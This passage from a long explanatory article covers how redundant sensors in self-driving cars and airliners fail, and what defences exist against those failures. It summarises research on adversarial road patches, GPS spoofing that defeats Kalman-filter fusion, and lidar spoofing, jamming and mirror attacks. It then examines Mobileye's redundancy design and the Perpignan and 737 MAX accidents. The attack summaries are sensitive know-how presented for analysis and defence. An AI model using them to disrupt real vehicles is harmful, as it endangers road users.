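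The road patch also worked only at close range. In one test it reduced accuracy by 59% at nine metres, by 9% at nine and a half, and by less than 1% at ten. A car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, so it should detect a pedestrian before the patch takes effect. The danger is greater for a car waiting at a junction or moving slowly in traffic. In their physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three volunteers beside a real patch and substituted the photographs into recorded sensor data. The volunteers' average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The researchers did not test a moving car, and they had full knowledge of each model.

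That last requirement may be weakening. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes objects that mislead both camera-only and camera-lidar detectors, designed using only the detectors' confidence scores. The objects also misled other detectors. An outsider would still have difficulty getting these scores from a production car, which normally shows its driver only the objects it has detected.

### How false satellite signals can push out correct lidar

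A car's lidar and inertial sensors should expose false satellite signals, because its position estimate draws on all three sources. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this on Baidu Apollo's positioning software, which is normally accurate to about five centimetres.

Apollo uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain measurements. The filter first predicts the car's new position from its inertial sensors. When a satellite or lidar measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

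new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

In one dimension, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) and R is the variance of the measurement. The more uncertain the prediction, the further the filter moves its estimate towards each measurement. The filter also rejects any measurement that differs from the prediction by more than 1.96 × √(P + R), a common statistical limit.

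This protection can make the filter reject correct readings. Suppose the prediction and each measurement have a typical error of 10 centimetres. K is then 0.5, and the filter rejects anything more than about 28 centimetres away, so one false reading can shift the estimate by at most 14 centimetres. Later lidar readings can correct that. If the prediction has a typical error of 30 centimetres, K rises to 0.9 and the limit to 62 centimetres, so one false reading can shift the estimate by about 56 centimetres. The filter then calculates the typical error of its estimate as less than 10 centimetres, because it has accepted a seemingly precise measurement. It therefore rejects the correct lidar reading, 56 centimetres away, as an outlier.

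Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect. In the real software it develops over several readings, and usually it does not develop. They searched a recorded drive in California for the most damaging false signals within ten-second periods. In 71% of these periods, even the worst signals moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres, which is not enough to take a car off a local road. In 14% they moved it by more than two metres. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the largest shift was under eight centimetres. Combining sensors therefore gave protection, but this failed when noise had already made the filter's position estimate uncertain.

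An attacker who can keep trying for two minutes is likely to encounter such a moment. Across six recorded drives, the attack shifted the estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. These figures use the best settings for each drive, which an attacker would not know beforehand. With settings chosen from other drives, the average success rates were 84.2% for off the road and 80.7% for the oncoming lane. Random false signals succeeded less than 4% of the time.

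The researchers did not transmit false signals to a real car. They assumed that the attacker could follow the victim's car and measure its position very precisely, and that the false signals would appear as reliable as real ones. For five of the six drives, they had no lidar map and assumed perfect lidar positions, which should have made the attack harder. When they connected the positioning software to the rest of Apollo in a simulator, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. Apollo's obstacle detection could not prevent these crashes because Apollo relied on its position estimate to stay on the road.

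Shen and colleagues suggest using the camera to detect lane markings as a cross-check. If the position estimate puts the car in the middle of its lane while the camera shows it crossing a line, one of the two is wrong. The check would have to allow for deliberate lane changes and worn markings. It is valuable because the camera measures the car's place in the lane directly, without relying on the filter that has gone wrong.

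### Why a wrong position also spoils the map check

A wrong position makes the car look up the wrong lane or road, even if the map is correct. If stickers have also hidden a stop sign from the camera, neither the camera nor the map lookup shows a reason to stop.

Extending the search area when the position is uncertain might not help. A standard Kalman filter calculates its uncertainty from the assumed precision of its measurements, not from whether they are correct. In the example above, the filter had an error of 56 centimetres but a calculated uncertainty of less than 10 centimetres. A car that uses this uncertainty to set its search distance would search a small area around the wrong position.

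Lidar can cause the same problem. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes experiments on real ground vehicles in which false laser signals shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. All three popular lidar positioning methods tested were affected this way. The paper warns that such an error could lead a car off the road or make it ignore traffic lights, presumably because a car uses its map to find the lights that apply to it. Since lidar also detects obstacles, an attack on lidar alone can affect the car's calculated position, its map lookup and its collision avoidance.

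The pattern of mismatches can help identify the cause. If one stop sign is missing but the kerbs, lane lines and other signs all match the map, someone has probably altered or removed that sign. If nearly everything is a few metres out of place, the error is more likely to be in the car's estimate of its own position. A car should therefore compare many features with the map before it uses the map to judge any one of them, and it should detect those features with more than one sensor.

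### Lidar spoofing on moving vehicles

Lidar spoofing means shining laser light at a lidar so that it records false distances. In 2024 a team from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan tested nine popular lidar systems, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*. The team could insert chosen false objects only into first-generation models. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognizable pattern, or fingerprint, which makes false echoes easier to reject.

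These protections did not stop the opposite attack, in which the team hid five real cars from a newer type of lidar, as Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports. Hiding attacks are the greater danger for newer lidars because drowning out a real echo is easier than imitating one convincingly. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that jamming leaves nearly random points with no trace of the original scene. Software that receives only those points cannot recover what was there, so the paper uses the full record of the returning light.

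Most earlier tests used stationary equipment or slow vehicles. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. Their attack hid an object from the vehicle's lidar at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres from the object, about the distance it needed to brake.

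The group also ran a removal test on a vehicle using Autoware's driving software, at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, with a licensed driver on board. It therefore tested high speed and the complete driving system in separate experiments. During a successful attack at 5 km/h, the software has far more time to fail or recover than it would in traffic. Neither experiment shows how often a robotaxi with cameras and radar would crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, traces how hiding an object from lidar can lead to a collision. One condition is that lidar dominates the sensor fusion. If the camera alone can trigger braking, the attacker has to attack the camera too.

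Some attacks need no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to create false obstacles and hide real ones, in physical experiments and with Autoware. Varying the pulses would hardly help, because the mirror returns the lidar's own light with the correct timing and fingerprint. A camera might detect the mirror's frame or edges, but a mirror, like the altered traffic cone, can mislead the camera as well as the lidar about what lies in that direction.

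### Testing whether the sensors agree

Consistency defences look for combinations of readings that could not all be true. If the satellite position jumps five metres sideways while lidar and the inertial sensors record smooth driving, at least one reading is wrong, even if each looks normal on its own. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to lidar positioning in *D-SLAMSpoof*. They developed a stronger spoofing attack that works in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, where earlier attacks often failed. Their defence compares the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with one from inertial sensors. It detected the attacks, including the new one, and reduced the resulting position error.

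An attacker with a laser cannot easily affect the inertial sensors, which makes them a good independent source, but the check has to allow for their accumulating errors. If the inertial estimate can drift by 1% of the distance travelled, it may be a metre out after 100 metres. A false lidar position that shifts no faster than this would look like normal drift. Shen and colleagues put the shift needed to leave a local road at only 0.9 metres. Comparing the sensors over shorter distances makes sudden shifts easier to detect but does not reveal slow ones.

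Other checks work only if the attacker leaves some sensors alone. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) discusses PhyScout, a defence that detects false satellite signals but fails if the attacker also manipulates the lidar and radar to match. The paper proposes two remedies, hardware that proves nobody altered a sensor's data on the way to the computer and sensors that an attacker would have to deceive by different methods. Only the second would help against projected images, mirrors or altered cones, since in those cases the sensor accurately transmits what it has measured.

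In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an attack that added a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. Both sensors placed the object at the same spot, so their agreement supported the false detection. Khan inserted both into the data and built no equipment. On a road, an attacker would have to keep the two illusions aligned as the car moved and overcome the pulse protections of newer lidars. The result shows a weakness in the logic of the check, but not that anyone can exploit it in traffic.

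Hiding an object from several sensors at once may be easier, because one altered object can do it without synchronization. When both of Apollo's models missed the traffic cone, both outputs showed a clear road, so comparing them would have raised no alarm. To catch an error that both models make, a check has to compare something closer to the original measurements, such as whether the lidar points show an empty road surface.

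Cheng and colleagues point out that a check may reveal a conflict between camera and lidar without showing which sensor to trust. A driverless car could slow down or stop whenever its sensors conflict, but then anyone who can cause a conflict could stop it, and jamming one sensor is easier than deceiving two.

False alarms limit this response as well. A check that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour. If one in a million produces a false alarm, each car will have one about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will have more than 1,400 a day. Requiring the conflict to last a full second would remove many of these alarms, but a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time, which is most of its braking distance.

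## Mobileye's two separate perception systems

The experiments with printed patches showed that a fused model can fail through its camera even when its lidar data is correct. Mobileye, the Israeli company whose older camera misread the taped speed limit sign, has one system that perceives the road with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete description of the surroundings, an approach the company calls True Redundancy. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras, which the company ran to make sure each system could support driving by itself. In a finished car, the camera system is the "backbone" and the radar and lidar system is the back-up.

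The separation can't be complete, because only the cameras can read signs and traffic lights. If stickers hide a stop sign, the car's second source is its map. True Redundancy mainly protects against failing to detect things the car could hit.

### What separation gains and loses

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues that the sensors in most self-driving cars are complementary, not redundant, because each supplies part of a single description. In it, the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says that a car with a fused system has to stop driving immediately if one part fails, while Mobileye's can continue. That claim is too strong, because Waymo fuses its sensor data and its car with the stuck branch still drove back to the depot.

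Mobileye also objects to the way a fused model learns. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, the slides for a 2024 talk by chief executive Shashua and chief technology officer Shalev-Shwartz, uses a toy example with three sensors. Each is wrong with a small probability ε, independently of the others. Radar and lidar report the answer directly, but the camera's answer is the product of three numbers, which takes a network much longer to learn. Training a separate system for each sensor and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of ε².

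A single network trained on all the data quickly learns to use radar and lidar, which are nearly always right. When those two conflict, its output is no better than a guess, so it is still wrong about as often as either sensor. Only these rare conflicts train the network to use the camera, so learning to use it takes about 1/ε times as long as it would with the camera alone, where ε is the error rate of radar and of lidar. If ε is one in 1,000, learning takes about a thousand times as long.

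The example proves that this can happen, but not that it happens in real cars, and the difficult camera and independent errors were both design choices. Developers of fused models can also train the camera's part of the network first, or withhold the other sensors' data during some of the training.

Keeping the systems separate also has a drawback, because each one can discard weak evidence that would be strong in combination. Suppose that 1 in 100 scenes of a certain kind contains a pedestrian. On a wet night, the camera data alone raises the probability to 40%, and so does the lidar data alone. If each system reports a pedestrian only above 50%, neither reports one. If the sensors' errors were independent, a fused model that used both sets of data would calculate a probability of about 98%.

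Two complete systems also need more software and computing power. Shashua acknowledges in Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* that a camera-only car is much harder to build than one that combines data from all its sensors. But the separation lets Mobileye sell the camera system on its own as SuperVision, a hands-free driver assistance system.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

When three systems make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake hard, the car can follow the majority. But Mobileye points out that three systems may draw three different lanes, leaving no majority. Averaging the lanes would be no better, because if one system draws a path to the left of a traffic island and another draws one to the right, the average path runs into the island.

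Mobileye's alternative has three parts: a primary driving system, a fallback driving system and a guardian. The primary and the fallback each propose a lane or a path, and the guardian only checks whether the primary's proposal is valid. If it is, the car follows the primary; otherwise it follows the fallback. This replaces an open-ended question with a yes-or-no one. It also avoids a false conflict when the primary and the fallback choose different but equally safe paths, because the two paths don't have to be compared.

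For a binary decision, such as whether to brake, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which will always match one of them.

The design fails only if at least two of its parts are wrong.

| Primary's path | Guardian | Fallback's path | What the car does |
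|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Right or wrong | Follows a right path |
| Right | Wrongly rejects it | Right | Follows a right path |
| Right | Wrongly rejects it | Wrong | Follows a wrong path |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Right | Follows a right path |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Wrong | Follows a wrong path |
| Wrong | Wrongly accepts it | Right or wrong | Follows a wrong path |

If each part is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent, the probabilities of the three failing rows add up to about 3ε², the same as for a majority vote among three. If ε is one in 1,000, the car follows a wrong path about three times in a million.

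Nothing checks the fallback, though, so a strict guardian can do harm if the fallback is poor. Suppose the primary is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the fallback once in 100, while the guardian accepts 1% of wrong paths and rejects 1% of right ones. The car then follows a wrong path about 12 times in 100,000, and in ten of those 12 the guardian had rejected a right path. This is still far better than using the primary alone, which would be wrong 100 times in 100,000. But a better fallback, or a guardian that rejects fewer right paths, would help more than a better primary.

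The design is part of the safety architecture that Mobileye published in November 2024. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, reduce that architecture to two requirements: the system must fail no more often than human drivers do, and it must take no unreasonable risks, with the company open about which risks it considers unreasonable. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* adds that the three-part design is for rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce. Engineers have to eliminate in advance any error they can reproduce on a test track, such as one involving a baby lying in the road.

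Other developers have arrived at similar structures. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz with primary, monitoring and fallback systems, and a decision system that chooses between them. Any component that makes this choice is a possible single point of failure. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that handover and voting rules add failure modes, which the research literature tends to neglect. For instance, a guardian that changed its verdict several times a second could send the car towards one side of the traffic island and then the other.

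Two papers tested related designs in simulation. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a fallback layer that replaced a learned planner's unsafe paths reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several ways of switching between driving systems. Some two-system designs kept the car safe when one system's description of the surroundings was faulty, but all of these had more collisions when the researchers put faults into both descriptions. Adding a third system, even a limited one, let the car keep driving more often.

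### How many hours of testing

In an editorial on supporting self-driving cars at scale, Shashua writes that Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million crashes with injuries, or roughly one per 50,000 hours at an average of 10 mph. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that each drove five hours a day would have such a crash every day even if it were ten times as safe as human drivers. Shashua therefore wants perception to be 1,000 times as reliable as a human driver, with one failure in 50 million hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses 30 mph for a similar calculation, which would lower the target to about 18 million hours.

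Such a low failure rate is very hard to demonstrate. A system that fails on average once in T hours has about a 5% chance of running for 3T hours without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours, a developer therefore needs about 30 million hours of driving without a failure. The developer may have to start again after changing the software.

If the car instead has two systems that fail independently, and harm occurs only when both fail in the same hour, each system can fail once in √10,000,000 hours, or about 3,160. Showing this takes roughly 9,500 failure-free hours per system. By the same method, Shashua's target of 50 million hours would require 150 million failure-free hours for a single system, or about 21,000 for each of two. These figures agree with the comparison on Mobileye's website between hundreds of millions of hours and tens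 of thousands.

The reduction in testing depends entirely on the two systems failing independently. If 1% of one system's failures occur in an hour when the other also fails, they fail together once in about 316,000 hours, about 32 times as often as the target allows. The developer can compensate by making each system more reliable, which takes more testing.

| Share of one system's failures that the other shares | Each system may fail once in | Failure-free hours needed per system |
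|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 3,160 hours | 9,500 |
| 1% | about 100,000 hours | about 300,000 |
| 10% | about 1 million hours | about 3 million |
| All (no benefit from the split) | 10 million hours | 30 million |

Even with a 10% overlap, separate testing appears to need only a tenth of the hours, but that excludes the time needed to measure the overlap, which the developer has to know. To show with 95% confidence that the systems share no more than 1% of failures, engineers would have to record about 300 failures of one system and find that the other worked every time. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes about 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole car. Gottschalk and colleagues found the same problem in their calculations.

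Recorded driving makes it easier to accumulate test hours. Mobileye says it can test its perception software on data from billions of miles driven by customers, and a billion miles at 30 mph is over 33 million hours. But few ordinary cars have lidar, so these recordings can be used to test the camera system but not to measure how often the radar and lidar system would have failed at the same time. A person or more reliable software also has to determine what was actually on the road.

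The one-hour unit is also arbitrary. If harm required both systems to fail in the same minute, the same calculation would give only about 1,200 hours of testing per system. Perception failures often last a second or two, so the hourly version is conservative for unrelated failures. That margin doesn't help when one scene makes both systems fail at once.

This argument also covers only missed obstacles. If the car braked whenever either system reported an obstacle, two systems that each report a false one once in 3,160 hours would together cause a needless stop about every 1,580 hours. Shashua's fleet of 100,000 robotaxis would make more than 300 needless stops a day, which is a good reason to add a third source to check against.

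### Approximate independence

Mobileye never needed perfect independence for its argument. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined a weaker condition, under which two systems with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ both fail with probability at most

c × p₁ × p₂.

If c is 1, the systems can fail together no more often than independent systems would. In the example with a 1% overlap, c is about 32. They showed that if three systems decide by majority vote, and each has probability at most p of a dangerous miss and at most p of a dangerous false alarm, the chance of either error in the combined system is at most 6cp². If c is small, testing each system for about 100,000 hours could support a claim of one dangerous error in a billion hours.

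They defended the assumption by looking at how sensors fail. Radar works in bad weather but can give false readings from metal objects, which seldom trouble a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar but cause different errors, since the camera misses objects while the lidar detects false ones in the airborne droplets. They added that a lidar affected by fog would report danger at high speed, so the car would slow down, which would make a needless stop much less dangerous.

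This answer is sensible but incomplete, because in fog a lidar can miss a distant car just as a camera can. The design then relies on radar, which is in the same system as the lidar, so how well it copes depends on how that system combines the two. The 2017 paper gives no measured value for c, and c may change as the systems improve. If engineers eliminate the easy, unrelated failures first, c will rise, because the remaining failures will come mostly from scenes that are hard for both systems. For example, a child who runs out from behind a van is hidden from every sensor on the car until the last moment.

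Systems with different sensors can also share errors because of how the company builds its software. Mobileye's map comes from cameras in customers' cars. If the map omits a barrier or puts a lane in the wrong place, both systems may start with the same error. The 2017 design also uses cameras to find the car's position on that map, so a camera fault could cause errors in a radar and lidar system that relied on that position.

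Training labels could also link the two systems' errors. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe software that labels recordings automatically, with help from a powerful lidar that scans in all directions. Lidar detects dark and mirror-like objects poorly. If such an object is missing from the labels, the camera model is trained to ignore something that the lidar also tends to miss. The software can avoid many of these errors because it runs after the drive and can use what the sensors recorded when the car was closer. It would not correct the labels for an object that the lidar missed from every distance.

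Mobileye applies the same formal rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to each system's description of the road. The rules define safe distances and how a car must respond when it gets too close. The company says that a car following them will never cause a crash, provided that it perceives the road correctly and the rules' assumptions hold. But a wrong assumption, for example about how hard the car can brake on ice, would affect both systems. The Waymo cars that hit a pole and drove into a flood had detected the danger, so a second perception system would have helped little.

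In an article carried by MacSurfer, car industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid raised the related objection that the code combining the systems' results also needs testing, which brings back some of the burden the split was supposed to remove. The three-part rule is short enough for engineers to examine line by line, but the guardian is harder to examine because checking a lane in an unfamiliar scene is itself a perception task.

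Mobileye also uses different methods within each system. The camera software, for example, detects vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras. These two methods can fail at different times, but both fail when dirt or glare blinds the cameras. Mobileye also has a network that goes directly from camera images to driving commands, which it treats as one more redundant part with a fairly high failure rate. The company would not trust such a network alone, partly because a model that imitates people learns to roll through stop signs, as most drivers do.

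### Robotaxis, and less lidar of its own

In the first years of True Redundancy, Mobileye mostly tested the two systems in separate cars. In April 2022, it released a video of a car driving through Jerusalem at night with both systems, the configuration the company planned to use for robotaxis.

Lidar has never had an equal place with cameras and radar in Mobileye's plans for private cars. In a fact sheet, Mobileye proposed cameras and radar on all sides but only one lidar, facing forward, mainly because of its price. Such a car could use camera, radar and lidar as primary, guardian and fallback for the area ahead. To the side or behind, two of the three roles would have to rely on the same kind of sensor, which makes shared failures more likely.

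Mobileye was also developing its own FMCW lidar, which sends out a continuous beam of varying frequency and can measure speed directly. In September 2024 it ended this work and closed the department, DoNews reported. It could still buy lidar from other companies, and at the start of 2025 Shashua still described a combination of three different sensors. Mobileye kept its own imaging radar, which produces a much more detailed picture than ordinary radar. *Mobileye: Radar sensor enables camera/LiDAR-independent environment detection* presents it as able to perceive the surroundings without cameras or lidar. If it can, radar could become a third separate system instead of half of the second.

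The main test of the design is Volkswagen's robotaxi. More than 100 were in road tests by April 2026, according to DoNews. In January, Mobileye (2026) reported that Volkswagen planned services in six cities by the end of 2027 and more than 100,000 vehicles by the end of 2033. Mobileye also said it was working towards removing the safety drivers, starting in 2026. It plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Volkswagen's commitment may not be permanent. In a commentary, *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?*, Herger (2026) questioned whether the carmaker would switch to Wayve, a British company that relies on a single learned driving model, but did not report a decision.

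In March 2026 the German certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for driverless cars, according to Mobileye (2026). A safety management system covers how a company finds, records and corrects risks, so approving it doesn't show how often the two perception systems fail together.

Driving the cars will produce that evidence slowly. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need about 82 years to cover 30 million hours, but only five months to cover the 150,000 failure-free hours that could show a rate below one injury crash in 50,000 hours, Shashua's estimate for human drivers. A fleet that size could therefore directly test Mobileye's 2024 requirement of doing at least as well as people, without any assumption about independence, but testing the earlier goal of 1,000 times better would take too long. Volkswagen's planned 100,000 vehicles could cover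 30 million hours in two months at five hours a day, but by then they would already be carrying passengers.

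## Aircraft sensors that outvoted the correct one

Airliners relied on redundant sensors long before carmakers debated them, and accident investigators have described in detail how that redundancy can fail. The aircraft systems involved followed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning, and the errors began with problems such as water and a faulty repair. But the computers still needed a rule for resolving conflicting readings.

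The sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Each has a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns with the airflow. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift.

### A rinse, and two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany had leased it from Air New Zealand and was about to return it. The flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before the return, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation authority.

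Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors, according to extracts from the BEA's final report in a case study by Albright (2016). The maintenance manual requires tape over the gap between each sensor and the fuselage, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the report. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze when the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet, because the heaters warm the vanes but not the inside of the sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes a test in which a high-pressure jet pushed a small amount of water into a sensor, enough to block it once frozen.

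Sensors 1 and 2 stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. They agreed so closely because both had been measuring the same steady flight when the ice fixed them in place. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

### How the computers compare three sensors

The *Interim Report* (2015) on a later Airbus A321 incident, by the German accident investigators (BFU), explains the comparison. The flight control computers average the three readings and reject any sensor that differs from the average by more than a set amount. If they have rejected neither sensor 1 nor sensor 2, they use only those two for further calculations.

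Suppose the frozen sensors read 4.2° and 3.8° while the third correctly reads 16°. The average is 8°, which is 3.8° and 4.2° from the frozen sensors' readings and 8° from the correct one. Whenever two sensors agree, the third is twice as far from the average as they are, so it is always the first to exceed the limit. By this logic, the working sensor could not have corrected the other two at Perpignan, because the computers would either have rejected it or left it out of the calculation.

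This rule has much the same effect as a majority vote. If each of three sensors is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, there are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p). All three are wrong with probability p³. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so three sensors are more than 30 times as reliable as one. The formula slightly overestimates the error rate, because it counts any two wrong sensors as a majority, and two unrelated errors would seldom produce similar readings.

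A common-cause failure removes both advantages. If a maintenance mistake makes two sensors freeze in the same way on one flight in 1,000, the majority is wrong about 0.13% of the time. Even if each sensor were ten times as reliable, the majority would still be wrong 0.1% of the time.

After such a mistake, voting can be less reliable than using one sensor, just as voting strengthens an attack on a sign detector when the attack works more than half the time. If the rinse gave each sensor a two-in-three chance of freezing at the cruise angle, the formula would give a 74% chance of a wrong majority, compared with a 67% chance that a single sensor is wrong.

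### The low-speed test

In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the pilot from stalling it. As the angle of attack rises, they first stop the automatic trim, which adjusts the tail to hold the nose up. They then apply full thrust, and finally limit the angle itself. The crew planned to check these protections by slowing the aircraft until they activated.

In Airbus's own programme, test pilots do this test at about 14,000 feet. They go over the minimum speeds beforehand and decide how to stop the test if the protections don't work. The crew at Perpignan were airline pilots who had not been trained for it. An air traffic controller had refused some of their manoeuvres because the flight plan did not cover them. The crew therefore improvised and began the test at about 4,000 feet, during the approach, and nobody called out the minimum speeds.

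The speed limits on the pilots' displays also depended on the frozen sensors. With the measured angle fixed, the limits fell in proportion to the aircraft's speed, so the crew were waiting for the aircraft to slow to a limit that kept falling. The aircraft slowed past 107 knots, the real minimum for the test, and seven seconds later, at 99 knots, the stall warning sounded. The warning came from sensor 3, the working sensor, which the aircraft's protections did not respond to.

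The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, as pilots learn to do. But because the protections had never activated, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The aircraft then rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to a mode without automatic trim. No one reacted to the message to trim by hand. With full thrust and the stabilizer still set nose-up, the nose rose to 57° and the captain lost control. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

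The BEA attributed the accident to the improvised test as well as the blocked sensors. On an ordinary flight, the two sensors might have stayed frozen until landing without anyone needing the protections. The crew assumed the system they were testing would work and left too little height to recover if it did not.

### A fault message about the wrong sensor

Six years later, the A321 in the BFU's report was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when two of its sensors froze in the same way. The manufacturer later found no contamination or damage that would explain why they froze.

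The A321's protections activated needlessly, whereas at Perpignan they had failed to activate. They activate at a lower angle as the aircraft gets faster, and during the climb that angle dropped below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick all the way back, and then had to keep pulling to stay level. About a minute after the autopilot disengaged, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one working.

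The aircraft's fault display also listed sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off the unit that processed that sensor's data. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at all three readings and said sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the flight controls changed to a mode without the protection, and the pilots no longer had to pull. They landed safely.

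The computers had correctly detected a disagreement but identified the wrong sensor as its cause. As an interim remedy, Airbus told pilots to switch off two of the three data units if the protection lowered the nose by mistake. This disabled the protection whichever sensors had failed, so pilots did not need to identify the faulty ones. The European regulator, EASA, made this procedure mandatory in December 2014. Its *AD 2015-0135R3* later allowed airlines to drop the procedure for certain combinations of sensors and flight control computers.

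### Two sensors on the 737 MAX, but only one in use

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but an automatic function called MCAS relied on only one of them. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow. According to the American aviation regulator's review of the redesign (FAA, 2020), MCAS compensated by moving the stabilizer to lower the nose.

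Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor, and nobody noticed before or after it was installed. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) found that MCAS had no other source of angle-of-attack data. FlightGlobal reports that a sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft failed during take-off. The BEA, which assisted that investigation, thought a bird had most likely broken off the sensor's vane, according to a forum copy of its comments titled *Official Report*.

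Each MCAS command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5°, at 0.27° per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel. But MCAS reset when they released the switch, and it lowered the nose again five seconds later if the sensor still indicated a high angle of attack. Repeated commands could move the stabilizer so far that the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone.

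Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. Even a working alert would not have stopped MCAS. The pilots had to do that, and Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming they would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew had switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Pilots could therefore intervene successfully, but not dependably enough to make up for a single point of failure.

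### What the redesign compares

The new software compares the two sensors once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5° for longer than a set time, it switches off MCAS and a related trim function for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for normal tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

If the sensors are within 5.5° of each other, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result, which starts at zero. For example, if the previous result was 2°, one sensor correctly reads 5° and the other reads 10°, the software uses 5°. A sensor that reads slightly too high therefore can't trigger MCAS early as the true angle rises. Including the previous result also damps fluctuating readings, but that result comes from the same two sensors, so it is not an independent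 third source.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, so the redesigned MCAS switches off. This is acceptable because an airliner rarely flies close enough to a stall to need MCAS, and without it the control column only feels too light near a stall.

If a sensor's electrical circuit breaks, the unit that receives its signal detects the break and marks that sensor's data as invalid, and MCAS continues with the other sensor. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor still sends a normal electrical signal, so only comparing the two sensors can reveal the error.

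| What goes wrong | Original MCAS, using one sensor | Redesigned MCAS, comparing two | A320-family protections, comparing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads far too high | Lowers the nose if it is using that sensor | Switches off | Reject that sensor and keep working |
| Two sensors freeze at a similar angle | Uses a wrong reading | Uses a wrong reading | Reject or leave out the correct sensor |

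The Perpignan sensors were only 0.4° apart, so they would easily have passed Boeing's comparison. Boeing also limited the damage MCAS can do with a wrong reading, which helps even if both sensors are wrong in the same way. MCAS can now act only once each time the measured angle goes from low to high, and it shuts down before it moves the stabilizer too far for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the column.

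### Checking the angle against the aircraft's weight

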